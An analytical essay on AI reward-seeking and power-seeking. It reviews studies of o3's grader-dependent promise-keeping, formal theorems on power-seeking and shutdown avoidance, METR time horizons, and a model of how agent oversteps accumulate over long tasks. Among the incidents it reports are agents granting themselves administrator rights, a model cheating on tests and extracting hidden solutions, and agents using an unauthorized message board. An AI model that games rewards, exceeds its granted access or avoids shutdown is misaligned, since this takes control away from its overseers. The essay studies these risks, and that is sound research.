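Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found signs of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of code while the user, or OpenAI's leadership, prefers another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes graders reward, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

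Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. How often the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early version much less.

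The late version's behaviour depended on a belief about what would earn reward, and changing the belief changed the behaviour. This is evidence against the view that training produces only simple reactions to situations. However, the result doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it satisfies the grader for some other purpose. It also doesn't show that every exploit comes from reasoning about reward. They note that a model can cheat by following a narrow learned heuristic, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering the reward process.

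### What longer training produces

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, doubts that current training leads to ambitious goals. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies won't run reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year, but perhaps on attempts of "a week or a month at most". (Interviewer Rob Wiblin's written summary gives only "a week at most".) This limit applies to each attempt at a task, not to the whole training process. Shah expects a model trained this way to take opportunities for reward within about that period. He thinks it would need goals that extend much further to have a reason to take over the world.

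Shah's argument fits the mathematics of credit assignment. If a credential becomes useful a month after an attempt ends, that adds nothing to the attempt's reward, so training never directly encourages the agent to keep the credential for later. Shah accepts that a model trained on short tasks might still generalize to longer goals, but he doesn't consider this the default prediction.

The main weakness of Shah's argument here is that an agent can gain a lot of power in pursuit of a small goal. The agent in the timestamp example took over a machine just to give a post the right time. Several such steps can leave an agent with broad access even if none of its goals extends past the end of the week. Shah's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that agents will pursue long-term schemes for power than to doubt that they will accumulate it by habit. In his defence, access that an agent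 gained for a week's task and no longer needs is less dangerous than access it means to use later.

Others expect longer training to produce agents that choose actions for their consequences. A language model first learns from text, by predicting each word from the words before it. Training treats those earlier words as fixed, so the model gets no credit for writing something that would make later words easier to predict. Reinforcement learning does give an action credit for what follows. On this view, agents should come to act more for the sake of outcomes as companies devote more of their training to reinforcement learning, on longer tasks that require more general problem-solving. Bostrom's argument would then apply to these agents, so they should also tend to seek power. Proponents expect some delay, because the model learns from text first and that learning seems to affect it deeply.

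An agent can learn from the consequences of its actions in training without weighing consequences when it acts, as in the three-move example. Modelling an agent as pursuing an outcome therefore does not establish what happens inside it. This explanation is most plausible for familiar tasks. When tasks vary a lot, an agent would need a very large stock of habits to cover them all, and a general ability to work out consequences may be easier to learn.

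A related argument is that when an agent's actions affect its reward only indirectly, training pushes its heuristics to draw on a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how the environment will behave. If an agent acts directly on the thing that determines its reward, a simple reaction can be enough. If the effect has to pass through several parts of a system, each of which also depends on other parts, the best action depends on all of them. With three new influences at every step, an effect five steps away can depend on up to 243 separate facts (3⁵), so reacting to the latest observation isn't enough. Once the agent has a world model, some heuristics may use it to search for actions that bring about a desired result, which is planning.

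This pressure is weaker in environments where the details largely cancel out. Many obstacles software agents meet are like this, because engineers designed the error messages to summarize a complicated system.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the claim about world models. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each of which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then one can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

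|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent goals of the form "achieve either this or that" and infer from its choice which option is more likely to succeed. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 subgoals and about 0.05 for one that can handle 201. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions yields no useful information about these probabilities.

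The theorem's assumptions are fairly demanding. The agent must see the full state of its environment, the environment's rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that deletes the only copy of a log file, because that agent can't get back to the earlier state. The agent must also succeed at a wide range of goals, so one with a few well-rehearsed routines may not qualify.

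A world model in this sense is not a represented plan. The theorem shows that the agent's choices, taken together, contain information about what its actions lead to, but not that the agent uses this information to look ahead. A large enough collection of habits could in principle satisfy the theorem, if training had fitted each habit to the environment. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that an agent could be good at many unfamiliar long tasks without knowing anything about where its actions lead, and an agent with that knowledge has much of what it needs to plan.

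However, learning to plan doesn't necessarily remove older habits. Suppose an agent learns early in training that asking for the broadest role nearly always lets it finish. It might later become able to identify exactly which permission each job requires. But if all eight attempts at a task succeed with the old habit, they all have an advantage of zero, so training on them does nothing to replace it. The pressure to plan comes from tasks where existing habits fail. An agent could learn to plan a difficult database migration and still ask for the broadest role whenever a server rejects a write, without working out which permission it needs.

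## Whether the power-seeking theorems cover agents that do not optimize

Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence. Other researchers have since proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power, and the best known of these assumes an agent that always chooses optimally. An agent that asks for the broadest role out of habit doesn't obviously meet that assumption. A later theorem doesn't require optimality, but applying it to habits takes some care because it is more about how an agent acquired its habits than about the habits themselves.

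### A definition of power

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function T(s, a) that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, as in the three-move example.

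An optimal policy gets the highest possible expected total of discounted reward. Call this total V*(s) for an agent that starts in state s. It measures how well the agent could do from s if R were its goal. Since power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect the reward for being there. The weights on the later rewards, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

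Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. In another state, the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks the one with the higher reward, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so this state has a POWER of 2/3.

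In a third state, the agent can stay or visit a neighbour, but the neighbour always sends it straight back. If the neighbour pays less, the agent stays put. If the neighbour pays more, the agent does best by alternating. In both cases it gets the larger of the two rewards on the first, third and fifth steps, and its own state's reward on the steps between. The averages are 2/3 and 1/2, which gives

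POWER = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (γ × 2/3 + γ² × 1/2 + γ³ × 2/3 + …) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59, between the other two. It rises to 2/3, the value for the free choice, as γ approaches 0, because an agent that gives weight only to the next step loses nothing by having to go back later.

These values depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only reward were in the dead end, the dead end would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed an argument that holds for most reward functions, regardless of which ones a person considers likely.

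### The symmetry argument

Suppose the agent has to choose between going left and going right, and each side has two states. On the right it can stay in either state, but on the left the second state always sends it back to the first. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right. We can therefore pair each reward function that makes left better with one that makes right better, by swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its counterpart.

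The swap doesn't always work in reverse, turning a preference for the right into a preference for the left. Suppose the first state on each side gives no reward, the second state on the left gives a reward of 0.9, and the second state on the right gives 0.8. A patient agent averages about 0.45 per step on the left, since it can be in the better state only half the time, and 0.8 on the right. After the swap, it averages about 0.4 on the left and 0.9 on the right, so it still prefers the right.

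Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. When they prove that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour going right as favour going left. This counts reward functions without estimating how likely a developer is to use each one.

The tendency disappears when γ = 0 and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent then compares only the next state on the left with the next state on the right, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. The extra option on the right is further ahead, so the agent ignores it.

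When only the agent's average reward in the long run matters (γ = 1), the theorem applies more widely, because the places where the agent can end up must still match on the two sides but the routes need not. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost stays in one "game over" state forever, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such an agent would generally try to stop people from deactivating it.

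The power-seeking theorems don't imply that an optimal agent always takes the option that gives it more power. In one published counterexample, one route keeps three end states open and another leads to only two of those three. With uniform random rewards, the first route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice only a third of the time, when the best end state is the one the second route leaves out. Otherwise, the first route is a detour. Similarly, an agent that optimized for the nightly sales report would ask for the narrow permission it needed if that was quicker to get. An agent with a habit of asking for the broadest role would ask for it even when that took longer, so a habit can lead to more power than optimizing for the task would.

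### Dropping optimality

Turner and colleagues admit that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition. It considers any decision rule with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a list of how much each outcome is worth. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if the same rearrangement of θ makes it more likely to choose from B than from A whenever it was more likely to choose from A before.

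Suppose a Pac-Man player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. Let A contain only death, and let B contain the two fruits. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and a player who maximizes utility chooses as follows:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
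| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two assignments favour death and four favour survival. We can prove this without listing all six. In any assignment that favours death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the player choose the apple. These swaps turn the first row into the third and sixth rows, and the second row into the fourth and fifth. No two swaps produce the same row, so at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

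The same argument proves the general theorem. If n different rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and no two results are the same, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

This proof doesn't require the player to maximize anything. A player who always chooses the worst outcome also survives under four of the six assignments. A player who picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is more likely to survive than die under two assignments, and the two are equally likely under the other four. The parameter doesn't have to represent a goal, either. If a dial has six positions and the player dies only when it is set to 1, the rule is retargetable, because moving the dial to any other position saves the player.

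A rule that always picks death, whatever the parameter, is not retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn". A rule that always picks the cherry meets the definition, but only trivially, because it never prefers death. We can't use the theorem to determine which of these two fixed rules an agent follows.

### What a training process can reach

A trained agent's responses may be as fixed as those of the stubborn rule, but Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. The training process takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a policy, which then produces trajectories. If changing the reward changes where those trajectories end up, the process is retargetable, even if no policy it produces can be redirected afterwards.

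They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose an agent gets its reward only for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Leaving the first room makes far more final screens possible, because the agent could end up in many other rooms with many other combinations of items. A perfect planner would therefore leave the room under most reward functions.

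Real training is less thorough. DQN, a well-known early method, explores too poorly to leave the first room. It never reaches a sword in another room, so a reward for the sword can't affect what it learns, and its training isn't retargetable away from the first room. A method that can explore three more rooms can find the sword. If it stays behind for the key, the key must be worth more, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Go-Explore, a later method built to explore thoroughly, is probably more retargetable still. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since being able to train agents for many different tasks is a large part of what makes a method good.

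They present much of this argument only semi-formally. They also wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents could not yet learn action sequences complex enough to resist their designers. The agent in OpenAI's training run that took over a whole machine to change a timestamp did learn to reach an outcome that required extra access, though it was not resisting anyone.

The DQN example suggests a limit on how far training can go wrong. A model that never tries a borrowed login during training can't be rewarded for using one. Training that starts with a cautious model may therefore be less retargetable towards overstepping, at least until the model oversteps by chance.

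### Four kinds of agent

Whether the theorems cover an agent that doesn't plan depends on what it does instead.

A myopic agent has no general tendency to seek power, because the advantages of power come later. In some situations, it even tends to lose power. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the five actions have different immediate rewards, climbing down has the highest in only one-fifth of the ways to assign those rewards to the actions, so an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward dies in the other four-fifths. An optimal agent that looks ahead survives under most reward functions. A myopic agent could still gather access if each step towards it happened to bring an immediate reward, for example if the agent were rewarded every time an error message went away, but that particular reward would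 then explain the behavior, rather than the usefulness of power.

An agent that acts greedily on learned values, like the one in the three-move example, has an optimal policy if its estimates are correct, so the original theorem fully covers it. A policy's optimality depends only on which actions it takes, so an agent can be optimal whether it plans ahead or just looks up values in a table.

If the estimates are only approximate, the theorem about retargetable rules may apply instead. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner that tries actions, sometimes at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it has tried every action approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of trials grows, so it soon behaves much like a maximizer. They show that the learner is retargetable to the same degree. For any given action, at least four times as many rearrangements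 lead it to one of the other four actions as to that one. This result concerns a single choice of action. They expect similar tendencies in multi-step methods stopped before reaching an optimal policy, but they have not proved it.

We can't use the theorems to predict what an agent will do if it has fixed reflexes that nobody trained, as a script does. After a refusal, a script might always ask for the broadest role and gain access wherever somebody grants it, or it might always stop and never gain access. We need to read the script or ask its programmer to find out which it does.

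The first script may not gain power at all. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five end states, but reaching two of them requires finding one specific action among an enormous number. With uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three end states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. A script behaves the same way whatever the reward, so under this definition its POWER is 1/2 in every state, with or without an administrator's credential. The credential still matters to anyone else who can use it or redirect the agent that holds it.

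The last kind of agent, a bundle of habits from a retargetable training process, most resembles the agents in the sales report and database examples. The theorem can apply to such an agent even though it has no goal and makes no plans. Suppose a developer trains an agent to produce certain results, and changing which results earn reward changes the habits the agent learns. If more of the possible results require broad access than don't, and the counting conditions hold, most settings of the reward will produce habits that obtain broad access.

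This reasoning works best for the outcomes that training rewards. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish procedures that are retargetable over final outcomes from those retargetable only over actions, which they consider less worrying but also less useful. A set of habits can belong to either category, depending on whether the agent learned them together on long jobs or separately on short tasks. If it learned them separately, the theorem gives a reason to expect each habit but doesn't predict their combined effect over a long job.

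### A trained agent in a new situation

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses a different weakness of the original theorem. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and an agent's behaviour in training rules out many goals it might otherwise have. Krakovna and Kramar therefore consider only the training-compatible goal set, which they define as all reward functions for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal.

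This set can contain goals that the developer never intended. In the game CoinRun, the agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never saw in training. Training didn't involve the rewards of these states, so we can rearrange those rewards and the goal will still be compatible with training. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of r once, and some other state gives a reward of q on each visit. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. Shutdown can be the best choice only if r is at least qV, so if V is greater than 1, r must be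 greater than q. If we swap the two rewards, visiting the other state repeatedly is worth rV and shutdown is worth only q. Because rV > r > q, the agent avoids shutdown.

With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three-quarters for three states and 99% for 99 states. The number of states that qualify depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.9, a state qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 moves and stay there indefinitely. With γ = 0.5, the agent must be able to reach it in one move, and with γ = 0, no state qualifies.

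Krakovna and Kramar's result is less helpful than Turner and Tadepalli's for agents that run on habit, because Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it optimally. The CoinRun agent may just have a habit of running right. In the game this looks the same as wanting to reach the end, and we could tell the two apart only by building a level that ends on the left. In a new situation, such an agent will do whatever its habit makes it do, and we can't work out what that is by counting goals.

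The theorems also assume that the agent learns a goal picked at random from the training-compatible set, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't reach any state it knows from training. The last assumption fits software agents poorly, because an agent on an unfamiliar server still sees familiar error messages, which trigger its habits. A penalty for every extra step would make some rewards negative and could make stopping more attractive. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and would like future work to relax some of them.

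### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney considers an agent that chooses between branches of a decision tree, without relying on reinforcement learning. In his simplest definition, one branch gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other branch does and something more. He proves that an agent with unknown goals is then more likely to choose the branch that gives it more power. But he thinks real options will rarely if ever meet this definition, because taking one opportunity usually means giving up another.

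Permissions may be an exception. A broader role on a server usually allows everything that a narrower one does, so an agent that gets the broader role gives up very little, though it may have to wait longer for approval or attract unwelcome attention. If an agent does choose by expected utility, Tarsney's result therefore predicts its choice of roles better than it predicts most choices.

Other choices can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because the second leaves at least an 8% risk of that outcome. The second option is better for an agent that wants only one outcome, since it gives a 25% chance of getting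 it, compared with about 11% under the first. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

He expects power to be a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve most goals better than nearly anything else. He means power over the world, but an agent can have something similar inside one machine. If it has administrator rights on the computer where its whole task takes place, it can produce almost any result the task could require.

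All these results concern agents that maximize expected utility. Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that training will turn any capable agent into a maximizer. According to that argument, agents with inconsistent preferences can suffer losses they could certainly have avoided, and training would remove this weakness. An agent with a habit of asking for the broadest role may make the same choice as Tarsney's maximizer, but it will keep asking even when the delay or the risk of refusal makes asking a bad idea.

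### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems give little support to the claim that AI agents will seize enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Many of them establish something weaker. Turner and colleagues, for example, show a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but not how much power an agent would pursue or how much it would harm others in doing so. Tarsney, replying partly to Thorstad, agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals, and tries to give one for at least some kinds of power. He does not claim to have defended the larger argument about catastrophe.

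The weaker conclusion is relevant to habits on its own. An agent that collects credentials while copying a database can cause trouble for the company that owns the database without wanting control over humanity.

Thorstad also complains that the theorems treat AI agents as wise fools, clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. He points out that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so anyone who expects a much more capable system to lack moral understanding or motivation has to argue for this.

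This objection is much weaker against an account based on habits. The agent in the database example might well give a sensible answer if someone asked whether an overnight job should leave a server-wide credential behind. But the agent acts out of habit, without that question coming up.

He also suspects that some of the threats in these models have simple fixes. For an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, he suggests that a developer could have the agent estimate how likely people are to find an action morally acceptable, and give less weight to actions they probably wouldn't. This could work for an agent that compares actions before choosing. It would help less with an agent that responds to a refused write out of habit, without comparing actions, unless training had made the check part of that habit.

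Thorstad's objection to what he calls designer neutrality matters more here. The theorems assume little about the people who design AI systems, so showing that a good reward function has many bad rearrangements doesn't show that a developer will end up with one of them. He adds that, according to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, such weak assumptions support only a few general tendencies, such as keeping options open and preserving one's current goals.

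Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by considering only goals that fit the agent's training, though they still assume that the agent learns one of these at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains another possible answer, though it appeared before Thorstad's paper. It argues that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected to be penalized for misbehaving, and that the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. This argument doesn't depend on random rewards, but it does assume that the agent already has goals and understands its training.

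A more recent argument, in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), avoids averaging over goals. Clark describes the theorems of Turner and his co-authors as results about tendencies across many goals, not facts about any particular agent. He argues instead that people's ability to override an agent lowers its expected success at almost any goal it treats as settled, so the agent has a reason to make an override less likely. This holds for each such goal separately, so the argument doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. But Clark assumes that the agent has complete and consistent preferences and maximizes expected utility, and he says that agents without such preferences fall outside his argument. The argument therefore still relies on an idealization that habits needn't satisfy.

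When an agent is a bundle of habits, the best answer to designer neutrality is to look at the rewards that developers actually use. The theorems count possible rewards, giving equal weight to one that checks only results and one that also checks permissions. But those two rewards are likely to teach an agent different habits. In OpenAI's timestamp task, an agent earned the reward after giving itself administrator rights.

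## Longer tasks and the number of obstacles in one run

An agent that oversteps at one obstacle in a hundred looks well behaved on a short task, where it may meet only two or three obstacles, but it will almost certainly overstep at least once on a long enough task. Its habits therefore matter more when it meets more obstacles in one run, and people are giving agents longer and longer tasks.

### How long the tasks have become

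The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

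GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 had reached about 3 hours by August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

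Even the 12-hour figure is rough, since METR's confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives some reasons for this uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. The best models also solve so much of the suite that too few failures remain to show where their limit is.

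Estimates of the growth rate differ too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series but 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. Over a year, a doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, every four months by 8, and every 89 days by 17. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts the current pace at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

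In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

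For at least one recent model, the time horizon depends mostly on whether cheating counts as success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, and that its methods included exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. The gap between the two figures suggests that much of the model's apparent success on the hardest tasks came from cheating.

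Agents do much worse in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. By comparison, METR's chart gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

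Naam uses these numbers to argue that forecasts of very rapid progress are wrong, but the same numbers are less reassuring about oversteps. An agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks is often stuck, and its habits for dealing with obstacles then affect what it does next. The risk of oversteps depends on how long the agent keeps trying, whether or not it succeeds.

### From task length to obstacles

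A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it or how many actions it takes. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent can often write a program in one go where a person would write it piece by piece. A model's horizon could therefore double without the agent taking more actions per run.

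The number of actions can also grow without any change in the horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are independent, but an agent that works through all of them in one run can meet obstacles in each. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, since they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent in a company may have to deal with other people's permissions, half-finished changes and servers under repair.

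Records of real use give a better idea of how many actions agents take. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding sessions with Claude and Codex, contains more than 665,000 agent steps. Each session can include several requests from the user.

| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in one session | 23 | 92.3 | 148 | 1,262 |
| Tool calls for one request | 1 | 8.9 | 23 | 95 |

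Most sessions are short, but one in a hundred has over fifty times as many tool calls as the median session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found a similar pattern. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than a hundred. The agent took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of the details. The study excluded sessions in which the agent runs without a person taking part, which may well be longer.

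Anthropic found in an earlier analysis that the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were also letting the agent work longer as they came to trust it.

Many connected runs can produce much larger totals. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in the July 2026 break-in at the company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many agents took those actions in separate runs, so each agent took far fewer.

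These figures count actions, most of which are routine, such as opening a file or running a test. If one action in ten met an obstacle, the median session in TraceLab would meet an obstacle about twice, and the session at the 99th percentile about 126 times. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and the true rate surely differs between a tidy programming exercise and a database migration.

### A simple model

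Suppose an agent meets n obstacles in one run and oversteps at each with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. It stays within its authority at one obstacle with probability 1 − p, and at all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one overstep is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A chain of oversteps needs more than one. To find the chance of at least three, we also subtract the chances of exactly one and exactly two:

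1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻².

With p = 1%, the results are:

| Obstacles in the run | At least one overstep | At least three oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

A run with 100 obstacles is about seven times as likely as a run with 10 to include at least one overstep, and about 700 times as likely to include three or more. Short tests can therefore give a reasonable idea of how often an agent oversteps, but they almost never show several oversteps in the same run.

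Three oversteps may be unrelated and so not form a chain. A chain can also include steps that aren't oversteps, such as the approved request for a broad role in the database example. The model therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often an agent takes steps that could form a chain.

When p is small, both chances depend almost entirely on the product np, which is the expected number of oversteps. The chance of at least one is close to 1 − e^(−np), and the chance of at least three is close to 1 − e^(−np)(1 + np + (np)²/2). An agent with p = 1% that meets 100 obstacles therefore has nearly the same chances as one with p = 0.1% that meets 1,000.

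To keep the risk per run constant, the rate of oversteps, p, has to halve each time the number of encounters doubles. Nobody has shown that encounters grow in proportion to METR's time horizon, but if they did, p would have to fall to about a third of its value each year at the slow estimate of the horizon's growth rate, and to about an eighth if the horizon doubles every four months.

A low risk per run can still add up when a company does many runs. With p = 0.01% and 1,000 obstacles, about 9.5% of runs contain at least one overstep, and only about one run in 6,500 contains three or more. A company that does 10,000 such runs would expect one or two with at least three oversteps.

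### When oversteps cluster

The model assumes that p is the same at every obstacle, which is unlikely. METR's results for GPT-5 show how much success depends on the task. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest. If agents overstep mainly when they are stuck, oversteps will be concentrated in the tasks that an agent can't do.

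Suppose that an agent never oversteps in nine tasks out of ten, and in the tenth it oversteps at 10% of obstacles. If all tasks have the same number of obstacles, the average rate is still 1%, but the results change considerably:

| Obstacles in the run | At least one, even risk | At least one, clustered | At least three, even risk | At least three, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
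| 100 | 63% | 10% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 99.7% | 10% |

When oversteps cluster in a tenth of the tasks, fewer runs contain any, because the other nine-tenths produce none however long they last. But at 100 obstacles, nearly every run with one overstep has at least three. In short runs, three or more oversteps are about 60 times as likely as they would be if the risk were the same for every task. A developer who tests an agent mainly on tasks it can do will see almost none of these oversteps.

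An overstep can also make the next one more likely, because it may give the agent new access or set a precedent in its context. Suppose p is 1% until the first overstep and 10% afterwards. Over 100 obstacles, the chance of at least one overstep stays at 63%, but the chance of three or more rises from 7.9% to 55%.

These two kinds of clustering can look the same in transcripts, because both produce a few runs with many oversteps. To tell them apart, one could run the same task many times and compare the rate of oversteps before and after the first one. The rate should be high from the beginning if the task's difficulty is responsible, but jump after the first overstep if one leads to another. This test isn't perfect, since an agent might become more willing to overstep simply because it has been stuck for a long time.

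### Evidence from OpenAI's hacking test

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to develop working exploits for software vulnerabilities. During the evaluation, many of them used a message board that agents had set up without permission. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the evaluation, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group.

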